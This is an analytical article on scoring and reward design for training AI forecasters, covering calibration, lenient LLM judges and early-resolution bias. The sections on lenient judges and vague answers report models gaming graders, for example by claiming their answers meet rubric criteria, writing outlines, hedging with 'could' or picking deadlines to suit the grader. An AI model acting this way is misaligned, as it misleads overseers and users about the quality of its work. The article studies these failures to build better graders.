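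For example, when asked which country would face a new 25 per cent American tariff by 30 July 2025, the untrained model answered South Korea with 85 per cent confidence. The right answer was India. After 400 training steps the model still said South Korea, but with 60 per cent confidence. After 800 steps it was still wrong, but with 30 per cent confidence, and its loss had fallen from 0.72 to 0.09.

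On a final test of 302 questions from May to August 2025, the trained model answered 33 per cent correctly. It had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI with fifteen times as many parameters.

### Why the model answered "Unknown"

Answering "Unknown" with zero confidence always scores zero. An honest guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right scores 0.01 on average under the joint reward and 0.11 under the sum. Guessing is therefore the best response under both, but only slightly so under the joint reward.

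Chandak and colleagues suggest that this discourages exploration. A right guess at 10 per cent confidence earns only 0.19 under the joint reward, compared with 1.19 under the sum. Right guesses are also rare on hard questions, so the model gets little reward for continuing to guess. Once it answers "Unknown" nearly every time, it no longer makes the occasional right guess it could learn from.

Overconfidence probably makes this worse. The expected joint reward is p² − (q − p)², which is positive only if q is less than twice p. A model that overstates its chances by more than that loses points by guessing and can stop the loss by answering "Unknown". The sum leaves much more room for error:

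| Chance that the guess is right | Joint reward if honest | Guessing pays if stated confidence is below | Sum if honest | Guessing pays if stated confidence is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0025 | 10% | 0.05 | 28% |
| 10% | 0.01 | 20% | 0.11 | 43% |
| 30% | 0.09 | 60% | 0.39 | 92% |

Early in training, a model like the one in the tariff example will often be above the lower limit. Answering "Unknown" then improves its reward faster than learning to report 10 per cent. Damani and colleagues' model answered about 60 per cent of HotpotQA questions correctly, so a typical guess earned far more than zero.

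The second accuracy point doesn't weaken the incentive to report honest probabilities, because it doesn't depend on the stated confidence. It also suits people who use the forecasts, because they can look into a name with a 10 per cent chance but not an answer of "Unknown".

### An honest probability for an empty answer

The joint reward encourages the agent to be honest about its confidence in its answer, but it doesn't require the answer to be informative. Suppose the question is who will be the next secretary general of NATO. The agent gives its favourite candidate a 40 per cent chance. It is 95 per cent sure that the job will go to a European politician, since every secretary general so far has been European. If the judge accepts "a European politician" as a match for the name of the person appointed, that answer earns 0.90 on average, while naming the favourite earns 0.16. With the sum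 as the reward, the averages are 1.85 and 0.56.

A vague answer is right whenever a more specific answer that falls under it is right, so it is at least as likely to be right. The best response is therefore the vaguest answer the judge will accept. Damani and colleagues' proof still holds, but its "likeliest answer" is the one most likely to satisfy the judge.

Chandak and colleagues took several steps to prevent this. Their questions specify the form of the answer, such as a full name, and they told the judge to match strictly, allowing only for things like common aliases. They used a small model, Qwen3-4B, as the judge during training and a different model, Llama 4 Scout, for the test, so that a model would not benefit from having learned to exploit the first judge. The two judges agreed on about 97 per cent of responses. When the researchers checked responses to 207 questions by hand,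 they agreed with the grading in more than 95 per cent of cases.

That is accurate enough for ordinary answers, but the average doesn't show how a judge treats vague ones. In the NATO example, a vague answer scores better on average than the best name if the judge accepts more than 42 per cent of such answers, which a strict judge won't do. On a harder question, where the best name has only a 3 per cent chance, the judge need only accept 4 per cent of vague answers. A judge with a low overall error rate can still reward vagueness on the hardest questions if its errors fall mainly on vague answers.

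Categories such as "a European politician" are only one way to be vague. Here are some invented chances of satisfying a lenient judge, with the joint reward for reporting them honestly:

| Answer to the NATO question | Chance of acceptance | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| One named candidate | 40% | 0.16 |
| A list of three candidates | 75% | 0.56 |
| "A European politician" | 95% | 0.90 |
| "The favourite could get the job" | 99% | 0.98 |

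If the judge only checks whether the right name appears somewhere in the answer, listing several names works, because each one adds another chance of including the right one. Using the word "could" works even better. A claim that the favourite "could" get the job looks right if the favourite gets it, and it still isn't wrong if someone else does. The agent can honestly report 99 per cent confidence in that claim, and its calibration will look excellent.

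Leaving out the deadline has a similar effect when the agent writes its own claims. "The favourite will become secretary general" can't be wrong while the favourite is alive and still wants the job. A judge that has to give a verdict today may be generous to a claim that could yet come true. (An agent that does state a date may also choose it to suit the grader, which is a separate problem.)

In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had helped to produce the estimate, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, but a State Department official had understood something much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent. He proposed giving each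 such expression a numerical range.

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who has run large forecasting tournaments, and the journalist Dan Gardner discuss a later case in *Superforecasting* (2015). In 2010, economists and commentators warned the chairman of the Federal Reserve in a letter that his bond purchases would "risk currency debasement and inflation". Inflation stayed low for years, but the letter gave no date, inflation rate or probability, and several signatories still stood by it in 2014.

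### What models learn from lenient judges

The clearest evidence on training with a lenient judge comes from studies outside forecasting, on medical and scientific questions whose answers are much longer than a name. Developers grade these answers with a rubric, a list of criteria each worth some points, and a judge model decides which criteria an answer meets. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) describes reinforcement learning as a stress test for such judges, because it can amplify even small systematic errors in scoring.

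One such error is to give credit for something that isn't in the answer. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) describes a patient who asks how often to have checkups after a heart procedure and whether this varies by region. One criterion requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model said only that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marked the criterion as met.

Fan and Yoon tested how often a model acting as judge gives credit for general statements that lack the content a criterion requires. They took 1,000 responses that had earned credit during training and had a stronger model delete everything that a particular criterion required, leaving the general statements in place. GPT-4o-mini still gave the credit in 82.0 per cent of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8 per cent. When they deleted general statements instead, the rates were 93.1 and 95.0 per cent.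 Deleting the required content rather than general statements therefore lowered the rate by only 11 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini and 25 for GPT-5.4-mini.

When Fan and Yoon trained a model against these judges, its reward rose but its scores from a panel of three stronger judges fell. GRPO reinforces responses that score above their group's average, so a single unearned credit can lead it to reinforce a response that would otherwise have scored below average.

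A model can also learn to tell the judge that its answer is good. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports this in a model that had first imitated a larger model's answers and then trained on rubric scores for science questions. When asked to derive a formula in statistical physics, the model wrote that it had presented the derivation, that the answer was at least 7,000 words long and that "the response meets the rubric criteria". The answer contained no derivation, but the judge gave it full marks.

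By step 600, a keyword search flagged 75.2 per cent of the model's responses for claims of this kind. Wang and colleagues had the same judge regrade the flagged responses, with instructions to give no credit for such claims alone and to quote the text that met each criterion. The average score over all responses fell from 0.830 to 0.422, and to 0.404 when they also removed credit where the quotation was missing or had no real content. The judge could evidently detect most of these empty answers when instructed to look for them.

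In another run, the model wrote outlines instead of answers. When asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmenting, it wrote instructions such as "Provide a quantitative example", and the judge gave the response 30 points out of 30. Regrading the suspicious responses from that run lowered the average score from 0.677 to 0.362.

The judge's leniency didn't always have this effect. Wang and colleagues also trained another model, which had started by learning from a larger model's feedback on its own answers instead of copying the larger model's finished ones. The same judge graded it, but the search flagged only 1.7 per cent of its responses. The larger model was told to maximise the rubric score when it wrote the finished answers. Wang and colleagues suspect that some of those answers contained claims of success and that the earlier model copied them, which gave training more of this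 behaviour to reinforce.

Adding up points for each criterion can encourage bad answers, even when the judge checks every criterion correctly. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical questions with this kind of grading. The model's score on criteria like those used in training rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on a separate set of criteria, which physicians wrote to test whether the answer made the right decision for the patient, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever", the model replied with nearly 11,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria for that case.

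The cause was visible in the reward before training. When the researchers edited answers from the untrained model, mentioning a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. Training made answers four times as long, but a version that produced answers 42 per cent shorter left the physicians' score almost unchanged, at 27.1, so length wasn't the root of the problem. The effect also varied by subject, as scores on the separate criteria fell less in science and dialogue and rose in creative writing.

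Answer matching is easier for a judge than medical grading, because the judge is given the true answer and makes only one decision. The medical results are a better guide to what could happen with longer forecasts, such as a report on the year ahead. Chandak and colleagues left out long forecasts because it is unclear how to grade them. A rubric for such a report might give points for naming a date, discussing the opposing case and explaining what would change the forecast. A model could then earn most of the points with a well-organised discussion of a vague prediction.

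### Making answers specific

The most reliable fix is to give the agent a fixed set of answers and ask for a probability for each one. Software can then grade the forecast, and the agent can't be vague. The drawback is that somebody has to list the possible answers beforehand, so the agent gets no practice at finding one that nobody listed. An "other" option makes the set complete but doesn't reward the agent for saying what the other outcome would be.

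Chandak and colleagues also object that a model with poor reasoning still gets half of all yes-or-no questions right, which makes the reward noisy. They trained one copy of their model on 20,000 yes-or-no questions and another on 20,000 open ones. The joint score on open questions rose from −0.009 to 0.086 for the copy trained on open questions, but only to 0.004 for the other. But training on open questions alone didn't improve results on yes-or-no questions, so they trained their final model on both kinds.

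A less restrictive repair is to make the agent fill in required fields, such as who, what, by when and according to which source. Software can then reject a claim with an empty field before any judge sees it. A list can also use fields, each with one name and its probability. If the agent gives three candidates chances of 40, 20 and 15 per cent, the joint rewards for the separate names add up to 0.16 + 0.04 + 0.02 = 0.22. The same names combined into one answer, with a 75 per cent chance, would earn 0.56. The grader has to merge duplicates in these lists, or the agent could list one person under two spellings and collect the reward twice.

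An answer must earn points only when all its fields are correct. If each correct field earned its own points, the agent could fill in the easy ones well and leave the important one vague, which is the half-credit problem again. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* offers some support for grouping. When a group of medical criteria earned points only if the answer met all of them, the physicians' score after training was 34.9, compared with 26.0 when the same criteria earned points separately. The grouped score was still far below the untrained model's 54.1, partly because points from different groups still added up.

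Required fields have several costs:

- Many good questions don't fit them. Chandak and colleagues kept only short answers without numbers, and this filter alone removed 59 per cent of the questions that had passed every earlier check.
- Every field is another chance to be wrong. Four fields that are each 80 per cent likely to be right, independently of one another, are all right only 41 per cent of the time. On hard questions this brings the agent back to the low probabilities at which it started answering "Unknown".
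- An agent can fill a field with something vague, such as "a major company" or "by 2040", so a judge still has to check the contents.
- A model can learn the format too rigidly. After training on mathematics, one of Damani and colleagues' models often found the right answer to other questions in its reasoning and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. One extra line in the prompt raised its accuracy on those questions from 43.8 to 49.8 per cent.

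A judge that must quote its evidence is useful for longer answers. Wang and colleagues have the judge copy the exact words that meet a criterion, and a program checks that those words appear in the answer. For a forecast, the judge could quote the words that commit the agent to an outcome and the sentence in a news report that settles it. In a related method by Fan and Yoon, the judge rates whether the answer meets the criterion, whether it contains the required content and whether the evidence supports it, and the answer's credit is the lowest of the three ratings. Removing the evidence checks lowered their model's scores by 1.2 points on one test and 2.6 on another, but they ran each version only once, so differences of this size could be due to chance.

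Quoting makes each judgement longer, so it takes more compute, and training needs a great many judgements. Quoting also catches only missing content, not vague claims, which are present in the answer and may well be true. For example, a judge can quote "a European politician" word for word and confirm that the new secretary general is one.

### Scoring a claim against its base rate

Vague claims earn too much because they were likely to be true anyway. A grader can correct for this by estimating the claim's base rate b, the probability that someone without the agent's research would give it, and rewarding only the improvement:

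reward = (b − c)² − (q − c)²

This is the Brier loss of the base rate minus the Brier loss of the agent. As with Metaculus' Peer score, honest reporting is still the best response for any given claim. The expected reward for an honest report is (p − b)², the squared distance between the agent's belief and the base rate. In the NATO example, with invented base rates, the order of the answers changes completely:

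| Answer | Agent's probability | Base rate | Joint reward | Improvement on the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One named candidate | 40% | 5% | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| "A European politician" | 95% | 93% | 0.90 | 0.0004 |
| "The favourite could get the job" | 99% | 99% | 0.98 | 0 |

This reward is again very small for unlikely answers. A name with a 10 per cent chance and a base rate of 1 per cent earns only 0.008, so the model might go back to answering "Unknown". Adding a full point for a right answer would help, but the two vague answers would then earn 0.95 and 0.99, and the named candidate only 0.52. The developer could instead add c − b, which credits the model for being right only to the extent that the base rate didn't already predict the answer. The named candidate would then earn 0.47, the European politician 0.02 and the 10 per cent guess 0.10. Neither Damani and colleagues nor Chandak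 and colleagues tested such a reward, so its effect in training is unknown.

The main drawback is that every claim needs a base rate, and few claims that an agent writes for itself have a market price or a clear historical frequency. A developer could use another language model to estimate the base rate from the wording of the claim, but each grade would then depend on an extra forecast, whose errors the agent could learn to exploit. If the other model has no access to recent news, it might give 60 per cent to an event already reported as settled. An agent that reports 98 per cent would earn 0.14 for the improvement alone, slightly more than for naming the most likely secretary general. Training would then favour claims whose estimated base rates are too low, including many about events already in the news.

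The base-rate model should therefore see the same recent news as the agent, but not the agent's reasoning or stated probability. This adds work to the grading, so it is worth doing mainly for agents that write their own claims. When the developer sets the questions, a required answer format and a strict judge prevent most vague answers with much less work.

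## Grading claims that resolve at different times

Even when a claim is precise and the judge is strict, the result can depend on when the developer grades it. The question "Will X happen by the end of December?" can resolve Yes as soon as X happens, but it can resolve No only after December ends. A developer who trains on the questions that have resolved so far will therefore have too many Yeses in the training data.

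Suppose a developer writes 100 such questions in January. Each event has a 30 per cent chance of happening by the end of the year, and the events that do happen come at an even rate. After four months about 10 questions have resolved Yes and none has resolved No. The table compares a forecaster who honestly says 30 per cent every time with one who always says 100 per cent, using the average Brier score (lower is better) on the resolved questions:

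| Date of grading | Resolved Yes | Resolved No | Always says 30% | Always says 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of April | 10 | 0 | 0.49 | 0 |
| End of August | 20 | 0 | 0.49 | 0 |
| Just before the deadline | 30 | 0 | 0.49 | 0 |
| After the deadline | 30 | 70 | 0.21 | 0.70 |

Until the last day of the year, an honest forecaster looks worse than one that overstates its probabilities, even though the Brier score is a proper scoring rule. A proper rule gives honest forecasts the best expected score only when the grader counts every outcome, and until that day the grader counts only the claims that have resolved Yes.

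A model trained on the April batch learns to forecast Yes, because the answer that gives Yes the highest probability gets the best reward in every GRPO group. The model doesn't have to learn anything about the events, because it can recognise this kind of question from a phrase like "by the end of December".

The bias is smaller but harder to notice when new questions arrive steadily. Suppose the developer adds 100 one-year questions at the start of every month for two years, then trains on all those that have resolved. The 13 oldest batches have fully resolved, with 390 Yeses and 910 Noes. The 11 newer batches add about 165 Yeses and no Noes. Yeses therefore make up 38 per cent of the training data, and the model learns to forecast that figure when the real chance is 30 per cent.

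The wording of a question can reverse the bias. "Will the ceasefire last until the end of December?" can resolve No at any time but Yes only at the deadline, so a model trained on the early batch learns to answer No. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, mention the question of whether a particular person will succeed a company's chief executive, which can resolve early to Yes if that person is appointed or to No if someone else is.

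### Early results in real records

In *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025), the economist Niklas Lehmann calls this the surprisingly-early bias. He simulated 100,000 events and a forecaster who knew the exact probability of each. Whenever he measured the results before all the deadlines had passed, the forecaster's probabilities appeared too low.

He then looked at 2,018 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus that had resolved by August 2024. Only 35 of them had deadlines still in the future, such as whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026. All 35 had resolved Yes, so including them raised the frequency of Yes, for a given forecast, by 1.47 percentage points, which is a lot for 1.7 per cent of the questions.

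The bias can also mislead people about how fast a field is moving. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* covers 41 questions about the dates of events in AI. Seven had resolved, six of them earlier than forecasters expected. The paper points out that when most questions have distant dates, the first to resolve tend to be those whose events happen earlier than expected, so this result doesn't by itself show that AI was advancing faster than forecasters thought. The paper therefore also checks how many of the 41 questions forecasters had expected to resolve by then. Of the four questions given a 25 to 50 per cent chance of having resolved, one had, which is about what the forecasts implied.

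Test sets made up of questions that have already resolved have the same problem. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a time traveller from 2035 who asks whether humans will find alien life before 2040. The answer must be yes, because the traveller couldn't grade a "no" until 2040. A language model can make the same inference if it knows roughly when the test is taking place.

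In one published test set of questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, at least 3.8 per cent were found to give away the answer in this way. One asked whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. In another set, the share was at least 10 per cent. If a model has a Brier score of 0.20 on ordinary questions and a perfect score on the giveaways, a 10 per cent share lowers its average to 0.18. That improvement of 0.02 is larger than the 0.012 by which Turtel and colleagues' trained model beat o1.

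Questions that a language model writes from old news reports can give away their answers for a different reason. Newspapers mostly report things that happened, and rarely mention when something unsurprisingly did not happen. On one set of yes-or-no questions written this way, Paleka and colleagues found that even weak classifiers were right more than 80 per cent of the time. Some developers add altered copies of the questions with the opposite answers. This helps balance yes and no, but many questions are still too specific for anyone to have asked beforehand, such as whether police would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit.

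### When the agent chooses the deadline

An agent that writes its own claims can take advantage of timing much more directly. Suppose the developer grades each claim four months after the agent writes it, with +1 for a hit, −1 for a miss and 0 for "too early to tell". The agent thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that two governments will meet within those four months:

| Claim | Hit | Miss | Too early to tell | Expected points | Success rate of graded claims |
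|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No meeting by Friday" | 98% | 2% | 0% | +0.96 | 98% |
| "A meeting within four months" | 30% | 70% | 0% | −0.40 | 30% |
| "A meeting within three years" | 30% | 0% | 70% | +0.30 | 100% |

The safe claim about Friday earns the most points. Moving the deadline for a meeting from four months to three years raises the expected reward from −0.40 to +0.30, because the claim could only be proved false long after grading. If the reward is the success rate among graded claims, the three-year claim is the best response even if a meeting is very unlikely. If unsettled claims count as successes, as "on track" predictions do in the *AI 2027* tracker, the three-year claim earns full credit whatever happens.

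Counting "too early to tell" as a miss doesn't solve this. The three-year claim would then score −0.40 as well, so information about the second and third years would not improve the agent's score. The highest-scoring strategy would be to make only safe claims about the near future.

A better solution is to have the agent write its claims as of a past date and allow only deadlines that have already passed. For example, a developer training in 2026 could give the agent news up to January 2025 and require every claim to have a deadline of 31 December 2025. Each claim is then either a hit or a miss, and the agent can't choose a nearer deadline such as Friday. It can still make a safe claim about December, so the developer also needs to reward claims for improving on their base rates.

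### When early results count for more

Early results can distort forecasts even if the grader eventually counts every question. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) found this problem in the scoring rule used by Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, and CSET-Foretell, a similar site run at Georgetown University.

On these sites, people can update their forecasts for as long as a question is open. The site calculates a Brier score for each day, averages the scores over the days when a forecaster had an active forecast, and multiplies the average by the participation rate, which is those days' share of the time the question was open. (The leaderboards first subtract the crowd's score, which doesn't affect the argument.) If a question scheduled for 100 days closes after 10 because the event has happened, someone who had an active forecast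 on all 10 days has a participation rate of 100 per cent. If the event hadn't happened, those 10 days would have made up only 10 per cent of the score.

To prove that this rule is improper, Sempere and Lawsen consider an event with a 10 per cent chance of happening after two weeks. If it doesn't happen then, the question resolves No after a year. A forecaster reports r for the first two weeks and zero after that. After a Yes the score is (1 − r)². After a No it is r² for two weeks out of 52 and zero for the rest, so the expected score is

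0.1 × (1 − r)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × r²

This is lowest when r is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 2/52), or 74 per cent. Without the factor 2/52, it would be lowest at the honest report of 10 per cent.

In general, if the event has probability p and can happen only after a share w of the question's scheduled life, the best early report is p/(p + (1 − p)w). An event that has a 1 per cent chance of happening on the first day of a two-year question therefore calls for a report of 88 per cent. (The paper gives 99.86 per cent, because it uses 1 instead of 0.01 for the probability.)

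The effect is smaller when the event can happen later. In another of Sempere and Lawsen's examples, the chance is 60 per cent during the first half of the question's life and zero afterwards. An honest forecaster expects a score of 0.168, while one who reports 75 per cent expects 0.150. They call this a 12 per cent improvement, dividing the difference by the lower score. Dividing by the honest score gives 11 per cent. Under the ordinary Brier score, the exaggerated report would have had a worse expected score than the honest one, 0.2625 compared with 0.24.

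At least one forecaster had noticed this incentive, and wrote under a question about an American antitrust lawsuit against Apple, Amazon or Facebook, "If this question resolves positively I will get a lot of points." The question could not resolve No for years, and he expected not to care about his score by then. Sempere and Lawsen also found that the probabilities forecasters gave for Thailand's prime minister leaving office started much too high, which is consistent with this incentive. They don't think forecasters did this deliberately. People may learn from the scores they receive, as a model does in training.

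Good Judgment, the company behind Good Judgment Open, told Sempere and Lawsen that it had raised the problem during the US government research programme in which its method was developed, but the other participants voted against correcting it. The company said that its professional forecasters use a separate platform with a proper rule.

The public site appears to have kept the old design. Good Judgment Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, updated in June 2024, still describes multiplying by the participation rate, and says that questions about whether something will happen "before" a given date generally close as soon as the event happens. CSET-Foretell later became the RAND Forecasting Initiative, which has since closed. Its archived leaderboards still rank people by the relative Brier score.

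Hoga and Lehmann show that impatience has the same effect as a faulty participation rate. Suppose an event has probability p, including a probability e of happening early, and the forecaster cares more about early scores, giving them a weight of 1 + k instead of 1. Under the Brier score, the best report is

(p + ek)/(1 + ek)

If p is 30 per cent, e is 10 per cent and early scores count double (k = 1), the best report is 36 per cent. Hoga and Lehmann found strong evidence in data from a forecasting tournament that people shift their forecasts in this way.

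A developer can give early results extra weight by accident. Suppose the developer trains the model every four months on whichever of the same 100 questions have resolved so far. Three rounds include the 10 earliest Yeses, two include the next 10, and only the final round includes the last 10 Yeses and the 70 Noes. Counting repeats, the model trains on 60 Yeses and 70 Noes, which favours a report of 46 per cent, even though the final round covers all 100 questions.

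### Admitting questions by their deadlines

The simplest fix is to choose training questions by their deadlines and ignore when they resolved. A question due in December stays out of the data until December is over, even if the event happened in March. For test sets, Paleka and colleagues similarly recommend using only questions that the developer could have resolved by now, whatever the answer. In the example with 100 new questions every month, choosing by deadline removes the 165 early Yeses, or 11 per cent of the resolved questions, and brings the share of Yeses back to 30 per cent.

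The deadline used for filtering must be the one the question had when forecasters answered it. For a question without an explicit deadline, such as who will become prime minister, Good Judgment Open sets a likely closing date and postpones it if the parties take longer to agree. Filtering by the revised date leaves out the questions that are running late, so the remaining data again contains too many early outcomes.

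Whether a selection of questions is biased also depends on the date of the forecast. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) describes a set of questions that were due to resolve, and did resolve, between 1 May and 15 August 2024. This selection is sound for forecasts made on 1 May, since any question that had resolved earlier was no longer open. For forecasts made months before, it would leave out the early Yeses and create the opposite bias. If a developer kept only those of the 100 questions that resolved in December, about 2.5 Yeses and 70 Noes would remain, and a well-calibrated January forecast of 30 per cent would look far too high.

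The main drawback of this repair is the wait. A question with a three-year deadline can't be used for training until three years have passed, so training data will consist mostly of questions with short deadlines. Developers can shorten the wait by asking about the same quantity or event at several fixed dates. For example, one evaluation in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) used 200 questions whose outcomes could be graded after 7, 30 and 90 days, while five later dates had yet to arrive. A developer can grade forecasts for the first three dates without waiting for the rest, because whether a date has passed doesn't depend on the answer.

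### Scoring every forecast date separately

If a forecaster updates a forecast over time, each day's score needs a weight that doesn't depend on when the question resolves. Sempere and Lawsen propose dividing the sum of the daily scores by the number of days the question was scheduled to be open, not the number it was actually open. In their two-week example, a Yes then also counts for only two weeks out of 52, so both terms of the expected score have the same factor and the best report is again 10 per cent.

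Metaculus uses this method. In 2016 it announced a scoring system that it said "fixes a concern with how early resolutions are treated" (*New scoring system*). Under its current rules, a question that resolves early gets a score of zero for each remaining day until its scheduled close, and those zeros count in the average. Higher scores are better, and not forecasting also scores zero.

Metaculus explains the reason with the question "Will a new human land on the Moon before 2030?" Without the zeros, a forecaster could start near 100 per cent, since any early resolution would have to be a Yes, and lower the forecast as 2030 approached. With them, each day works like a separate question with a fixed weight. The drawback is that people who correctly forecast an early event get a surprisingly small score, and Metaculus has a section of its help page for those who wonder why. (It calls its method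 "score truncation", while Sempere and Lawsen use "truncate" for the mistake that it avoids.)

This method corrects the weights but not the selection of questions. A developer who downloads only resolved questions will still have too many that resolved Yes early, however carefully the site scored them, and must also filter by deadline.

In training, each forecast date can be a separate task with its own reward. In *AlphaBet*, Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 106 billion parameters, this way on 1,028 Polymarket events. The agent forecast most events on several dates, which gave 3,965 tasks. The reward for each task was the negative Brier score of that day's forecast, minus any penalties for formatting errors. GRPO compared answers only with others for the same event and date, so a forecast made months ahead wasn't compared with one made the day before.

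To find out whether the extra dates helped, Ye and colleagues trained a second copy of the model on one date per event. They chose these dates evenly from the early, middle and late parts of the questions' lives. On 230 later events, the copy trained on single dates had a Brier score of 0.668 and named the right outcome 47.2 per cent of the time. The one trained on several dates scored 0.626 and was right 50.5 per cent of the time. It improved most on forecasts made long before the event resolved:

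| Time left before resolution | Improvement in Brier score from multi-date training |
|---|---|
| More than 14 days | 0.072 |
| 7 to 14 days | 0.051 |
| 3 to 7 days | 0.035 |
| Less than 3 days | 0.017 |

Early forecasts probably have more room for improvement, because shortly before an event the news often makes the answer fairly clear. On FutureX, another set of forecasting questions, the difference was smaller, with scores of 0.528 and 0.540. The experiment also doesn't fully isolate the benefit of returning to the same event, because one copy trained on nearly four times as many different tasks, although both had the same amount of training per step. A comparison with 3,965 separate events, each with one date, would show whether repeating events at different dates has an effect beyond adding tasks.

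Ye and colleagues also let the agent keep a notebook from one date to the next. The agent scored 0.630, slightly worse than without the notebook. They suggest this is because each date has its own reward, so the agent gets no credit for writing a note that helps it later.

Two details can bring back the early-closure problem. The first is averaging rewards across forecast dates. The training objective in *AlphaBet* adds up the rewards for an event's forecast dates. If a developer divides this sum by the number of dates, the first forecast gets full weight when the event happens before the second date, but only a tenth of that weight when the question stays open for ten dates. Early forecasts would then drift upwards, as they do on Good Judgment Open.

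If a developer spreads four forecasts evenly between a question's opening and its actual resolution, and the event happens early, all four fall in the first few weeks. Forecasts from those weeks would then come disproportionately from questions about to resolve Yes. Using fixed calendar dates, such as the first of each month, avoids this.

### Forecasting when the event will happen

A forecaster can also give probabilities for when an event will happen instead of a single probability for one deadline. Thinking Machines describes how Mantic's agent does this for questions of the form "Will [event] occur before [date]?" The model lists several scenarios that could lead to the event, weights each one, and gives a distribution for when the event would happen in each. Software combines these into one curve of the probability that the event will have happened by each date, and reads off the value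 at the deadline.

Suppose an agent thinks that talks between two governments have a 40 per cent chance of going well. A meeting would take six months on average if they go well and five years if they go badly. If the chance of a meeting stays constant over time within each scenario, the probability of a meeting is 23 per cent within four months and 45 per cent within a year. Both probabilities come from the same cumulative probability curve, so the agent can't give a shorter deadline a higher probability than a longer one.

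Mantic trained its model on about 10,000 questions with deadlines. The model predicted a curve of probability over time, and its reward was based on the Brier score of the probability at the deadline, so the rest of the curve didn't directly affect the reward. The model gained more from training with both the tools for producing the curve and prepared research than without either, but this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the curve from that of the research.

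A developer who grades the whole curve can use outcomes much earlier. In the example with 100 questions, an honest forecaster's curve reaches 10 per cent at the end of April and 30 per cent at the end of December. On 1 May the developer can check the April value against all 100 events, of which 10 have happened and 90 haven't. The honest forecaster scores 0.09, while one who was certain each event would happen by then scores 0.90. The early results are now unbiased because the events that haven't happened count too.

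The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, extends this to every possible deadline. For each date, it takes the squared difference between the curve and the outcome (1 if the event had happened by then, 0 if not), and adds these up over time. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (Taggart, Loveday and Louis, 2026) shows that a grader can stop the sum at a fixed date and still have a proper score for the curve up to that date. If the developer stops at the end of April, the honest forecaster's average score is about 0.05, while a forecaster who expected every event to happen immediately averages 0.95.

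They prove that the same can't work for a forecast of the average time until the event. Two forecasters might agree on everything up to April but disagree about the following ten years. Their averages would differ, and nothing that happens by April could show which is better. The median is easier to grade, because a forecaster whose median lies beyond the cut-off only has to say so. A developer who wants a single date from an agent should therefore ask for the median, the date by which the event is as likely as not to have happened.

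Grading each question as soon as its event happens can distort even a forecast of the whole curve. Hoga and Lehmann prove that when earlier scores count for more, the curve that scores best under the CRPS never gives an early date less probability than the forecaster believes it has, and generally gives it more. The developer should therefore grade all the questions at the cut-off, including those whose events haven't happened.

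The cut-off can be further away for some questions than for others. By May, a developer will have followed a question that opened in January for longer than one that opened in March. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (2026) offers a general method of working out what the forecast implies for the data the grader will actually have, and scoring that. The method is proper as long as the follow-up length is independent of the event's timing, given the information used for the forecast. A developer who stops following a question because the event has begun to look unlikely breaks this condition.

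## Choosing among proper scores for training

A developer who has precise questions and counts every outcome still has to choose a scoring rule. The best response under any strictly proper score is the honest probability, so a perfect forecaster would report the same numbers under all of them. But a model in training makes errors, and the scores differ in how heavily they penalise each one.

### What an error costs

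Suppose an event has a 1 per cent chance and a model reports 5 per cent. Under the Brier score, this adds (0.05 − 0.01)² = 0.0016 to the expected loss. Reporting 54 per cent when the chance is 50 adds the same amount. Under the log score, the added loss from reporting r when the probability is p is

p ln(p/r) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − r))

Under the log score, reporting 5 per cent when the true probability is 1 per cent adds 0.025 to the expected penalty, and reporting 54 per cent when it is 50 per cent adds 0.003. The log score therefore penalises the first error roughly eight times as heavily. This weighting would probably suit an insurer, since a 5 per cent risk calls for five times the premium of a 1 per cent risk. Someone deciding which of two election candidates to prepare for would care more about the error near 50 per cent.

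Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, explain such differences in terms of decisions like the flood warnings discussed earlier. Imagine many users, each of whom acts when the forecast passes their own threshold. A report of 5 per cent instead of 1 misleads only the users whose thresholds lie in between. Every proper score for a yes-or-no event adds up the losses of such users, giving a weight w(t) to those with threshold t. The added loss from reporting r instead of p is therefore

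∫ₚʳ (t − p) w(t) dt

If w(t) is 2 everywhere, this equals (r − p)², the Brier penalty. The log score's weight is 1/(t(1 − t)), which is 4 at 50 per cent and 101 at 1 per cent.

Buja and colleagues also proposed beta scores, a family with weights proportional to t^(α−1) × (1 − t)^(β−1). Beta(1,1) is equivalent to the Brier score and Beta(0,0) to the log score. Larger values of α and β concentrate the weight around α/(α + β). Beta(2,8) is centred on 20 per cent, which suits a user who considers a miss four times as bad as a false alarm. Another option, the spherical score, takes the probability given to the actual outcome, which is an improper score by itself, and makes it strictly proper by dividing it by √(r² + (1 − r)²).

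| Score | Where most of the weight lies | Penalty for 5% instead of 1%, relative to 54% instead of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | Spread evenly | 1 |
| Log | Near 0 and 100% | 7.7 |
| Spherical | Somewhat more in the middle | 0.4 |
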